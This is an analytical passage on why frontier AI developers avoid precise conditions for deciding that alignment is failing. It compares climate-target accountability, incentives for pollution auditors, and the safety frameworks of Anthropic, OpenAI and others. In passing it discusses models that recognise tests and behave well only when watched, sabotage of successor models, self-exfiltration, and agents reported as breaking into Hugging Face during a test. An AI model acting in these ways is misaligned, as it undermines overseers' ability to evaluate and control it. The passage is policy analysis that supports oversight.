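| Failed | 88 (8%) | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 (31%) | 0 | 0 |

So almost four companies in ten missed their targets or stopped reporting on them. Some of those that stopped reporting had moved on to a more ambitious goal. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, whose financial statements in 2020 left out its target for that year and instead included plans to roughly halve emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. But companies would have missed 63 per cent of the disappeared targets that Jiang and colleagues could check against disclosed emissions. The pandemic doesn't explain much of this, since only 15 per cent of the disappearances happened in 2020.

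Companies that missed their targets seemed to face few consequences. Share prices and trading volumes showed no significant reaction in the days around the news of a failure. Jiang and colleagues also found no significant changes afterwards in shareholder proposals, media sentiment or environmental ratings, apart from a lower score from one rating agency for companies that had missed easy targets. Yet when companies first announced the targets, media sentiment towards them and their environmental ratings improved.

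The experiments and the field study disagree mainly because of who knew about the broken promise. In the experiments, every respondent learned what the leader had promised and then done. Of 78 sustainability reports from companies that had failed, only 26 disclosed the failure, and the media covered just three failures, all at companies that had disclosed them. Two of the three, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, had the failure in a headline. From the day before the article to ten days after it, their shares did worse than expected by 4.2 and 5.8 per cent respectively, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases are weak evidence, and other news may have moved the shares. Still, their experience seems much closer to that of the leaders in Tomz's experiments than the other 86 companies' experience does.

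The audiences also differed. Tomz asked citizens to judge a leader in a military crisis. Investors may never have cared about the emissions targets, since share prices didn't move when companies announced them either. Investors do punish companies for missing other kinds of targets. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier research linking missed earnings targets to falling share prices, smaller bonuses and the departure of chief executives. But companies report earnings on a known date under accounting standards, whereas nobody has settled who sets or enforces standards for emissions targets.

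Some kinds of scrutiny may even encourage companies to stop mentioning their targets. Targets disappeared more often in countries that required environmental disclosure or put a price on carbon. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to let a target disappear than to miss it. This evidence is only suggestive, because countries differ in many other ways. By contrast, both failures and disappearances were less common where the press was freer.

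With penalties this low, a company's promise should be only weak evidence that it intends to follow through. The record fits this fairly well, since companies that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental performance.

This makes it harder to explain by self-interest alone why developers don't say what would convince them that alignment is too hard. If precise promises bring praise and can be dropped without penalty, a cynical developer ought to publish an impressive one and quietly delete it later. One possible explanation is that frontier developers are few and closely watched, so they would expect to be written about, as FedEx was, if they dropped a promise. Another is that they don't know what to measure. A company can state an emissions cut in tonnes, but there is no comparable unit for how badly alignment must go before a developer stops. The climate data don't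 show which explanation is right, but the first predicts that developers will be precise about other safety matters that few people follow, and the second predicts that they will be precise wherever there is something to count.

### Who pays the checker

Even a well-known threshold with an agreed scale can fail if the wrong person takes the measurement. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who measures pollutants at the plant. The limits are exact, such as 150 milligrams per cubic metre for particles in boiler smoke. The state's High Court created the system in 1996 with safeguards that look sensible. For instance, an auditor may serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and can lose its licence for false reports, but the plant chooses and pays the auditor.

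Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned about half at random to new rules, which lasted two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
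- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the real cost of the work. Other plants reported paying about 24,000, which was less than proper sampling would usually have cost.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings earned more than those whose readings didn't.

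The researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants under the old rules to check the auditors' readings. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of those plants as within the limit for particles, and 73 per cent as in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59 per cent of the plants over the limit and 19 per cent in the band. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

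Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these same firms reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules, so the fall did not come simply from replacing auditors with more honest ones. Some misreporting continued, as auditors at those plants still put 39 per cent of particle readings in the band just below the limit, where the engineers found only 14 per cent.

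About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants in the comparison group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from one plant to another.) The difference depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because most of the improvement came from the worst polluters. They had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

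Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of changing who pays. They doubt that the parts would work well alone. With a flat fee but no random assignment, for instance, a plant could still seek out a lenient auditor. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, though that comparison wasn't randomised. The researchers also caution that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries.

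For a developer, the most useful lesson concerns results just below the limit. When a threshold is published, the person taking the measurement knows which results will cause trouble. The invented audit condition allows five misses out of twenty. If the company also picks and pays the laboratory that plants the goals, we should expect many results of four and five. The laboratory doesn't have to falsify anything, because if it wants to be hired again, it can plant goals that are slightly easier to find.

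Random assignment, a central fund and repeat tests would help with that. A second laboratory could train goals of its own choosing into a few extra copies of the model and see whether the auditors did equally well. But the industrial plants changed their behaviour partly because the regulator acted on the audit reports. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. An honest audit of an AI model would also need to lead to some consequence.

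The repeat readings worked in Gujarat because a second engineer could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. Planted goals can be checked in much the same way because the laboratory knows what it planted. But the test stands in for the question of whether a model has goals that nobody planted, and there is no independent way to check that yet.

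## What developers' published safety frameworks say

As of late 2026, no frontier developer is known to have published a condition for concluding that alignment is too hard. But their safety frameworks do address misalignment, and some contain several parts of a crisp condition. The parts they leave out are useful evidence of why developers stay vague, because self-interest, honest uncertainty and the collective action problem would each lead to different omissions.

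### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It covers four dangers: known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems, and AI that automates research. For each, Anthropic gives a threshold, the steps it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do, and its recommendations for the whole industry.

The misalignment threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity" for acting on their own and for subterfuge. Anthropic worries that such a system could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. In the near term, it mainly has in mind models used inside AI companies, which could tamper with the training of their successors or with evidence about their own safety.

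Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system make "a strong argument" that it won't do this. At first the argument might be that the model isn't capable enough. Later it would probably have to rest on monitoring, limits on what models can change without review, and evidence that the models aren't inclined to deceive people. Anthropic plans to describe its own models' capabilities and inclinations, its monitoring, and the remaining risk in regular Risk Reports. It also expects to meet the industry recommendation but won't guarantee it, partly because models may get better at detecting and manipulating tests.

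Anthropic is more exact about procedure. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If it decides that a model it is using internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who is in charge of the policy, decide whether an assessment is adequate and what to do next. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals creating similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve it.

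Anthropic specifies what to observe (whether it can make a strong argument), who decides, and the dates. But it doesn't define how strong the argument must be, and its plan for misaligned systems includes no consequence for failing to make it.

Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. Both depend on its rivals and involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

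Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind. The collective-action explanation predicts this exception, and Anthropic gives the same reason for it in the policy. But the collective action problem can't explain why the policy doesn't say what counts as a strong argument.

Anthropic's promise to delay while it is in the lead is probably the closest any of these developers has come to a pessimism condition. If Anthropic were well ahead and spent three years unable to argue that its models were under control, it would have to remain paused for that whole time. Even then, the policy would not require it to conclude that its approach had failed.

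Anthropic also writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. It paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

The board can change the policy if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the change. The board must consult the Trust but doesn't need its consent, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. For this reason Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considered version 3.0 a plan of action with trust as its central principle, rather than a set of commitments. Another revision may be coming, as UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic is considering changes to preserve human control over the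 development of its models.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on loss of control. The document is meant to explain how the company meets new legal requirements, and OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. By August, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The breach happened in July, when OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

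OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework treats misalignment mainly as a risk that safeguards must address once a model is dangerous enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company, since the previous version had only one sentence on alignment. But it also pointed out that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

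OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI wrote that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so during research it depends heavily on containment and keeps frontier models off the live internet. It also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training than before.

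A model that fails its review is held back. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards. But OpenAI can hold back a model without concluding that the methods used to align it don't work. The company can retrain the model and try again as often as it likes, and it hasn't announced how many failures would lead it to doubt the whole approach.

OpenAI has started publishing the sort of evidence that a rule for concluding that alignment is too hard would need. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour that the company had seen in the previous six months. This counts somewhat against the prediction that developers will rarely publish unflattering results. A threshold based on the number of reports would be a bad idea, though, because OpenAI could stay under it by looking less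 hard for such behaviour.

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. The framework relies on capability thresholds, which the company calls critical capability levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, says the new version merges misalignment with the risks of AI doing machine-learning research. It calls the update an improvement overall, but finds the new governance section thin and criticizes the framework's continued reliance on the company's internal judgement. When introducing an earlier version, Google DeepMind (2025) said it would aim to inform the relevant governments if a model reached a critical level and posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. This is one of the weaker promises a pessimism condition could contain, but Google DeepMind ties it to a model's capability.

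The table applies the four-part test to these three developers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | Whether it can argue that its models won't commit sabotage | Evidence of aligned behaviour at each stage | A critical capability level, with the risk unmitigated |
| Threshold | None for a "strong" argument | No stated level of assurance | For capabilities only |
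| Who decides, and when | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, every 3–6 months | Company leadership, overseen by a board committee, before each stage | The company's own judgement |
| What follows | A public report, and a delay only in two situations involving rivals | The model doesn't advance | Safeguards, and perhaps a warning to governments |
| Escape clause | A delay can end when Anthropic loses its lead | Requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | In the February 2025 version, adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar protocols |
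| Who may change the policy | The board, after consulting the Trust | Company leadership, with advice from an internal safety group | The company |

*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab releases high-risk AI* (2025) quotes the conditions on OpenAI's escape clause. Before loosening its requirements, OpenAI would "rigorously confirm" that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and assess that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI has therefore given more detail about what would make it relax its safeguards than about what would make it give up on alignment. Both decisions involve predicting an uncertain future, but it is much easier to see what a rival has released than to tell whether a research programme is failing.

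Meta has added a section on loss of control to its framework. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, it judged that the risks remaining after safeguards, including loss of control, were "acceptable" for Muse Spark as deployed in Meta's own assistant. That judgement is about one release, and a model can be safe enough to release even if nobody knows how to align its successors.

xAI went further towards precision in its framework of August 2025. It set a numerical limit on dishonesty as a condition for deploying a model: the model must lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. This is an observation, a threshold and a consequence in a single rule. It is also a poor rule, since a model that lied in 49 per cent of cases would pass. So a developer can put a number on something close to misalignment if it wants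 to, but precision alone is worth very little.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including all five discussed here, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain what they would do if a model reached them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

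The companies had therefore accepted something close in form to a clear stopping condition. The commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, and they concern the risk from a model rather than the difficulty of alignment. But a company that had tried everything and still couldn't prevent a dangerous model from pursuing its own goals presumably couldn't keep the risk tolerable. If it had set a threshold for that risk, it would have to stop.

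Developers also made these promises together, which should have eased the collective action problem. Google DeepMind called the commitments an important step when it updated its framework the following February. But the wording that followed still leaves plenty of room to continue development. Anthropic now describes what would keep catastrophic risk low across the industry, but says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to doing it. That is hard to reconcile with a promise not to develop a model whose risks are intolerable, unless a risk counts as tolerable when rivals are also taking it.

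Without enforcement, each signatory to a collective promise could doubt that the others would keep their word, so the collective-action explanation still holds in a weaker form. It can account for developers' reluctance to stop, but not for their failure to define "intolerable" clearly.

### What graders can and can't measure

Coggins and colleagues (2025) sorted the provisions in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework by whether they demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or merely allow an action. They then compared the risks the framework covers with those in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of possible harms from AI.

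"The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices" finds that the framework calls for OpenAI to evaluate only a small minority of AI risks. It also concludes that the framework encourages the company to deploy models whose dangerous capabilities are rated "medium" and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones.

This method is useful because a framework can sound strict while permitting almost anything. But its results depend on how the researchers interpret each provision and which catalogue they choose. OpenAI deliberately limits its framework to severe harms, so the framework would score badly on breadth even if it handled those harms perfectly.

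Two other groups published grades for AI companies in July 2025. The French nonprofit SaferAI scored developers on how well they identify, analyse and treat risks and on how they govern the process. Anthropic came first with 35 per cent, followed by OpenAI (33), Meta (22), Google DeepMind (20) and xAI (18). The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an index in which independent experts graded companies in six areas. No company got better than a D for existential safety planning, meaning its preparations for keeping very advanced AI under control. Both sets of grades predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks.

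None of this work can show why a threshold is missing. A company might leave one out because it doesn't know what to measure or because it would rather not be held to a measurement, and its framework could have the same wording and get the same grade either way. Counting words such as "may" and "consider" doesn't help, since scientists and lawyers both use them to be cautious. Differences within a single framework are more revealing, because the same company wrote all of it under the same general pressures.

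### The case for honest uncertainty

Anthropic is far more exact about weapons than about misalignment. Its threshold for known types of weapon concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, the threshold is whether a well-resourced team could use a model in place of one of the world's leading specialists. Anthropic adds in footnotes that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, that there might be hundreds of such specialists, and that the harm would be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse. The misalignment threshold depends on words such as "extensive", "moderate" and "plausible".

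The "Critical" cyber threshold in OpenAI's framework roughly covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In 2026, OpenAI applied this threshold to an upcoming model, Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* says that, based on internal tests and expert opinion, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had such capabilities.

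Capability thresholds are easier to write than alignment thresholds because a capability can be demonstrated. If a model breaks into a test system, researchers have evidence that it can break into similar systems. They can also give novices a model and see how far they get with a laboratory task. But a test of alignment has to establish what a model would do in situations that matter, including those with no apparent monitoring. A model that can recognise a test may behave well only during the test.

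Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned. An aligned model always passes the test. A misaligned model always passes if it recognises the test, and fails 90 per cent of the time if it does not.

| Chance that a misaligned model recognises the test | Chance that a model which passes is misaligned |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 9.2% |

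Passing the test cuts the chance of misalignment by almost nine tenths in the top row but hardly changes it in the bottom row. Developers don't know which row describes their model, because a model that hides its goals might also hide that it has recognised the test. A pass mark that was reasonable for one model could therefore be meaningless for the next.

The same difficulty is visible in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August. It argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", a serious fault that nobody has found and that affects a model's behaviour broadly, is very unlikely. Four claims support this:

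- Experience with earlier models makes it unlikely.
- Experience with training processes deliberately designed to produce bad models makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training these models received makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The alignment assessment of the models themselves makes it unlikely.

The conclusion is stronger than any of the four claims, which is reasonable if they are largely separate evidence. But if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, both its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones could be misleading. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations, along with the chance that relevant capabilities change suddenly as models grow. Given such dependencies, a figure such as "2.3 per cent" would look more accurate than it is, so grading the claims in words seems defensible.

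Anthropic's attempt to define its automated-research threshold precisely also supports the honest-uncertainty explanation. One way to meet the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. In the policy's example, if models' effective scale (which counts both computing power and better algorithms) would normally grow 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double speed, the equivalent of two normal years.

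That threshold is very precise, but it has been hard to apply. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of it required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In April it clarified the definition, which could be read as a doubling of either AI progress or researchers' productivity. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI was greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady because other sources of progress were slowing down. Anthropic admitted in the change log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

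METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August report using private data from Anthropic and still disagreed with the company about whether its models had reached the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Days later, according to a company filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before the filing, it had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

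A company that struggles this much to measure its own rate of progress would surely struggle more to measure how close alignment research is to failure. Even in biology, where the thresholds are most exact, Anthropic ended up in the "grey zone" that Karnofsky described. Anthropic acknowledges the general problem in its policy, writing that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold.

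### Is the gap about measurement or cost?

This case has two weaknesses. The first is that test recognition mainly makes *good* results uninformative. In the example above, only misaligned models fail, so a failure proves misalignment however often models recognise the test. Failures become rarer, falling from 9 per cent of models in the top row to 0.9 per cent in the bottom row. A pessimism condition depends on bad results, so meeting it would still be informative. Real failures are less clear-cut, since a model might misbehave because it thinks the test is a game, and a developer could often fix the fault. The condition might also stay unmet even if alignment were hopeless. An unmet condition therefore shouldn't reassure anyone, but that is only a weak reason not to set one.

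Second, uncertainty doesn't stop Anthropic from setting a numerical threshold. It published one for automated research, found problems and revised it. It could do the same with alignment, for instance by promising to announce that its approach is in doubt if outside reviewers reject its argument against sabotage in two consecutive Risk Reports. The policy already provides for outside reviewers and requires that they have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic would need no new measurements, but it would have to commit to acting on the reviewers' judgement.

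Another explanation is that developers are precise where precision commits them to little. Crossing the weapons threshold obliges Anthropic to maintain protections it already has. Crossing the automated-research threshold brings security projects, more monitoring and sometimes an outside review, and it leads to a delay only if certain conditions about rivals are met. A finding that alignment is too hard would threaten the whole business. Misalignment is harder to measure than weapons capability, and acting on it would also do more damage to the business, so comparing the two can't show which difference explains the vagueness.

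It would be more informative to look at things that are easy to measure but burdensome to act on, or hard to measure but easy to act on. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold, which it defined well before any model came close, is a reasonable example of the first kind. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that when Astra came close, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards during training. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. OpenAI was precise even though acting on the threshold would be a burden, which suggests that measurability matters. However, that burden probably seemed remote when OpenAI wrote the threshold, and the company began rewriting the framework soon after having to bear it. If the new version keeps the cyber threshold as exact as before, that will count against the self-interest explanation.

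Automated research is hard to measure, and the immediate consequences are fairly mild. Anthropic was precise about it anyway, which suggests that developers are vague more because of the consequences of being precise than because measurement is hard.

Anthropic's plans for when AI automates research include a pass mark for testing its jailbreak defences, but not for the item just before it, assessing its models' alignment. Anthropic plans to test the defences until its own testers are better at finding ways round them than all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such flaws. The alignment assessment will include adversarial exercises to test its auditing methods.

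Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for the jailbreak goal and met it on 6 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It compared an automated system with the results of bounties on its biological-weapons defences between April and September. An auditing exercise with planted goals could have a similar pass mark. Planted goals are an imperfect substitute for natural ones, but Anthropic has already accepted bounty hunters as an imperfect substitute for the state-backed attackers it is worried about.

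This seems to support the explanation that developers stay vague to avoid the consequences of being specific. If the jailbreak testers had fallen short, Anthropic would have needed to improve them, whereas repeated failure by the auditors would suggest that nobody can verify whether its models are aligned. But the consequences would have been modest if Anthropic had made the auditing target a public goal rather than a commitment, as it did with jailbreaks. Its researchers may instead have thought that finding planted goals was too weak a test of whether auditors could find real ones.

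A larger study could do better than these single cases. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with such policies, which should supply well over a hundred separate conditions. One group of specialists could rate how measurable each condition is, and another could estimate what it would cost the company to meet it. A third group would score how precisely each condition is worded, without seeing either set of ratings. If, among equally measurable conditions, the more expensive ones were vaguer, self-interest would be the better explanation. If they were no vaguer, honest uncertainty would be the better explanation. The study would need enough conditions that are measurable but expensive, and developers may have written few of those.

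## Anthropic's pause commitment and why it was removed

For almost two and a half years, Anthropic publicly promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. The case is unusually well documented because Karnofsky explained the change at length and critics had kept a record of what Anthropic's staff said earlier.

### From September 2023 to May 2025

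In the first version of its policy, dated 19 September 2023, Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More capable models belonged to higher levels, which required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the weights. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models that needed stricter safeguards than it could supply.

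Anthropic described the rule to outsiders in similar terms. In its announcement, it wrote that the scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind, and argued that this gave the company a direct incentive to solve the safety problems. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed the British government's support for such policies, said the company was adopting its protocols "unilaterally", and called the pause commitment perhaps the protocols' most notable aspect.

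When Anthropic first made the rule, it described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more. The rule also had an exception for an "extreme emergency". GovAI gives the policy's example, in which a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence.

Anthropic revised the policy three times before it withdrew the promise. These are the main things it loosened, with the reasons Anthropic gave in its change log:

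| Date | What Anthropic loosened | Its reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | It replaced tests chosen in advance with a general argument that a model is far enough from each threshold | Fixed tests may miss new dangers or be too cautious |
| October 2024 | It allowed six months rather than three of improvements to a trained model before full retesting | Frequent testing crowded out better testing |
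| October 2024 | A model's ability to replicate itself would prompt more tests, no longer stricter safeguards automatically | That ability didn't need level 3 safeguards at the degree first considered |
| March 2025 | It dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before developing models at the level below | Thresholds don't come neatly grouped in levels |
| May 2025 | It excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level 3 security must stop | Few employees could steal a model, and theft wasn't the main danger at that level |

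Anthropic also made additions, including written reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards, and a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Each reason in the table is plausible on its own. The May 2025 change has the most awkward timing, because Anthropic switched on its level 3 protections the same month and so had to meet the standard it had just narrowed.

The October 2024 version also had a much wider escape clause. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other frontier developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and put serious effort into persuading the American government to regulate. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online comparison with the 2023 version, points out that the new version also dropped containment, which includes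 stopping a model from copying itself out of the company, and dealt only with security.

Despite all of this, the main promise remained in place in May 2025, when Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

### When version 3.0 still requires a delay

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contained no such commitment. Anthropic promised to keep the level 3 protections it already had, whatever its rivals did. It turned the stronger safeguards for future models into recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic has kept that division in later versions.

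What remained were the two promises to delay that still stand in the present policy. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model (one that crosses its automated-research threshold) or is about to, whether it must delay depends on which rivals are close to having one too:

| Rivals close to a highly capable model | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
| --- | --- |
| None, and Anthropic has clear evidence of this | Yes, until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
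| Some, and there is strong evidence that all of them can make such an argument | Yes, until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| Two, of which only one can make such an argument | No |
| Anthropic can't tell | No |

Anthropic is therefore free of the promise if it lacks information, just as it is if a rival is careless. A third commitment applies when a rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic would then make a significant effort to match it, but wouldn't necessarily delay anything.

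Karnofsky describes these conditions as a signal of intentions rather than a serious attempt to solve a coordination problem, and thinks their benefits and downsides are both small. He objects to anything stronger because Anthropic often can't find out how good a rival's safeguards are, or even how capable the rival's unreleased models are. A promise to pause unless rivals proved themselves careful could therefore force a halt that had serious downsides and that nobody thought wise.

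GovAI describes the change as a switch of default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals were careless. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them if its rivals are careful or far behind. So only the old policy required strong safeguards when nobody knew what the rivals were doing.

### The argument for withdrawing the promise

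Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and began pushing for the rewrite the next month. He gives his reasons as his own views rather than the company's. The first concerns what the old promise would soon have required.

Staff generally took the higher levels to mean protecting the weights from state-backed thieves, and Karnofsky thought this couldn't be done in time without a pause or its equivalent. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years, and the pause might have had to last for years. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". This example is slightly misleading, because GovAI equates Anthropic's next security standard with the level below.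 But if Karnofsky is right about the timing, the company couldn't have met the lower standard in time either.

Anthropic's central argument is that during such a pause, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Karnofsky adds that a lone pause would look like a false alarm and would probably help rivals raise money and recruit. He also thinks people take a proposal for a draw more seriously when it comes from somebody who is winning. If so, a developer that stopped alone could make a general halt less likely, because it would lose the position that made its proposal credible.

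A lone pause would have been less of a worry if governments had stepped in, which was part of the original plan. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it might be unable to provide the later safeguards alone. It hoped that by the time they were needed, there would be clear evidence of danger at its thresholds and governments would act on it. Karnofsky recalls that the prospects for strict regulation were near their peak then. Prominent scientists had just begun to warn of catastrophe, and Britain was about to host a summit on AI safety. By 2026, Anthropic found that the evidence at its thresholds was ambiguous and that American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Several laws now require developers to publish safety frameworks, but Karnofsky doesn't think any government has come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause.

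Some people outside the company agree. Mowshowitz quotes David Dalrymple, who argued that voluntary slowdowns had been a nice idea when they might have led to an international agreement. Dalrymple thought such an agreement was no longer plausible, so racing was the right move even for someone who cared only about the outcome for humanity.

The argument depends on some premises that Anthropic can influence. GovAI accepts that the collective action problem is real, but thinks that a company which sees regulation as the only solution should campaign for it harder than Anthropic does. One reader of Karnofsky's post, I.M.J. McInnis, objected that developers help to create political will, and in McInnis's view Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spent years telling the public that a pause wasn't worth considering. Another reader pointed out that a careful developer that does whatever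 it takes to keep up with a careless one will end up behaving much like it. Anthropic's presence at the frontier would then do less good than the argument assumes.

Karnofsky argued against keeping the promise and later invoking the old escape clause, which already covered careless rivals. He expected that invoking it would alarm nobody and would teach other developers that they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He also thought that staff couldn't work from two incompatible plans, one listing achievable improvements and the other listing whatever it would take to make the risk low.

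### How a costly trigger distorts the measurement

His other main reason is that the promise was already affecting how Anthropic assessed its models. He gives the example of two thresholds from the old policy. A model would cross the first if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the second if it could dramatically speed up AI research. The mechanism works like this:

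1. If Anthropic declares that a model has crossed either line, the policy requires safeguards that the company can't supply in time.
2. The declaration would therefore force it to pause or slow down, which could do it great damage.
3. The people assessing the model know this. They may also believe, as Karnofsky did, that the pause would do the public little good.
4. The evidence is ambiguous, so they have to use their judgement.
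5. They come under pressure to judge that the model lacks the ability, or that the safeguards will be strong enough when the company needs them.

This can matter even if nobody lies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evidence about five successive models puts the chance that each has crossed the line at 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 per cent. Assessors with nothing at stake might declare a crossing at the third model, the first that is more likely than not to have crossed. If they knew that the declaration would halt the company, they might want to be 80 per cent sure and wait for the fifth. They could honestly describe the evidence about the third and fourth as inconclusive.

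From October 2024, the policy was supposed to prevent this by requiring Anthropic to show that a model was far enough from each threshold, so inconclusive evidence should have counted as a crossing. Anthropic applied that standard at level 3, switching on its biological protections in May 2025 without waiting for proof of danger. It could afford those protections, and has since described their cost to the company as reasonable.

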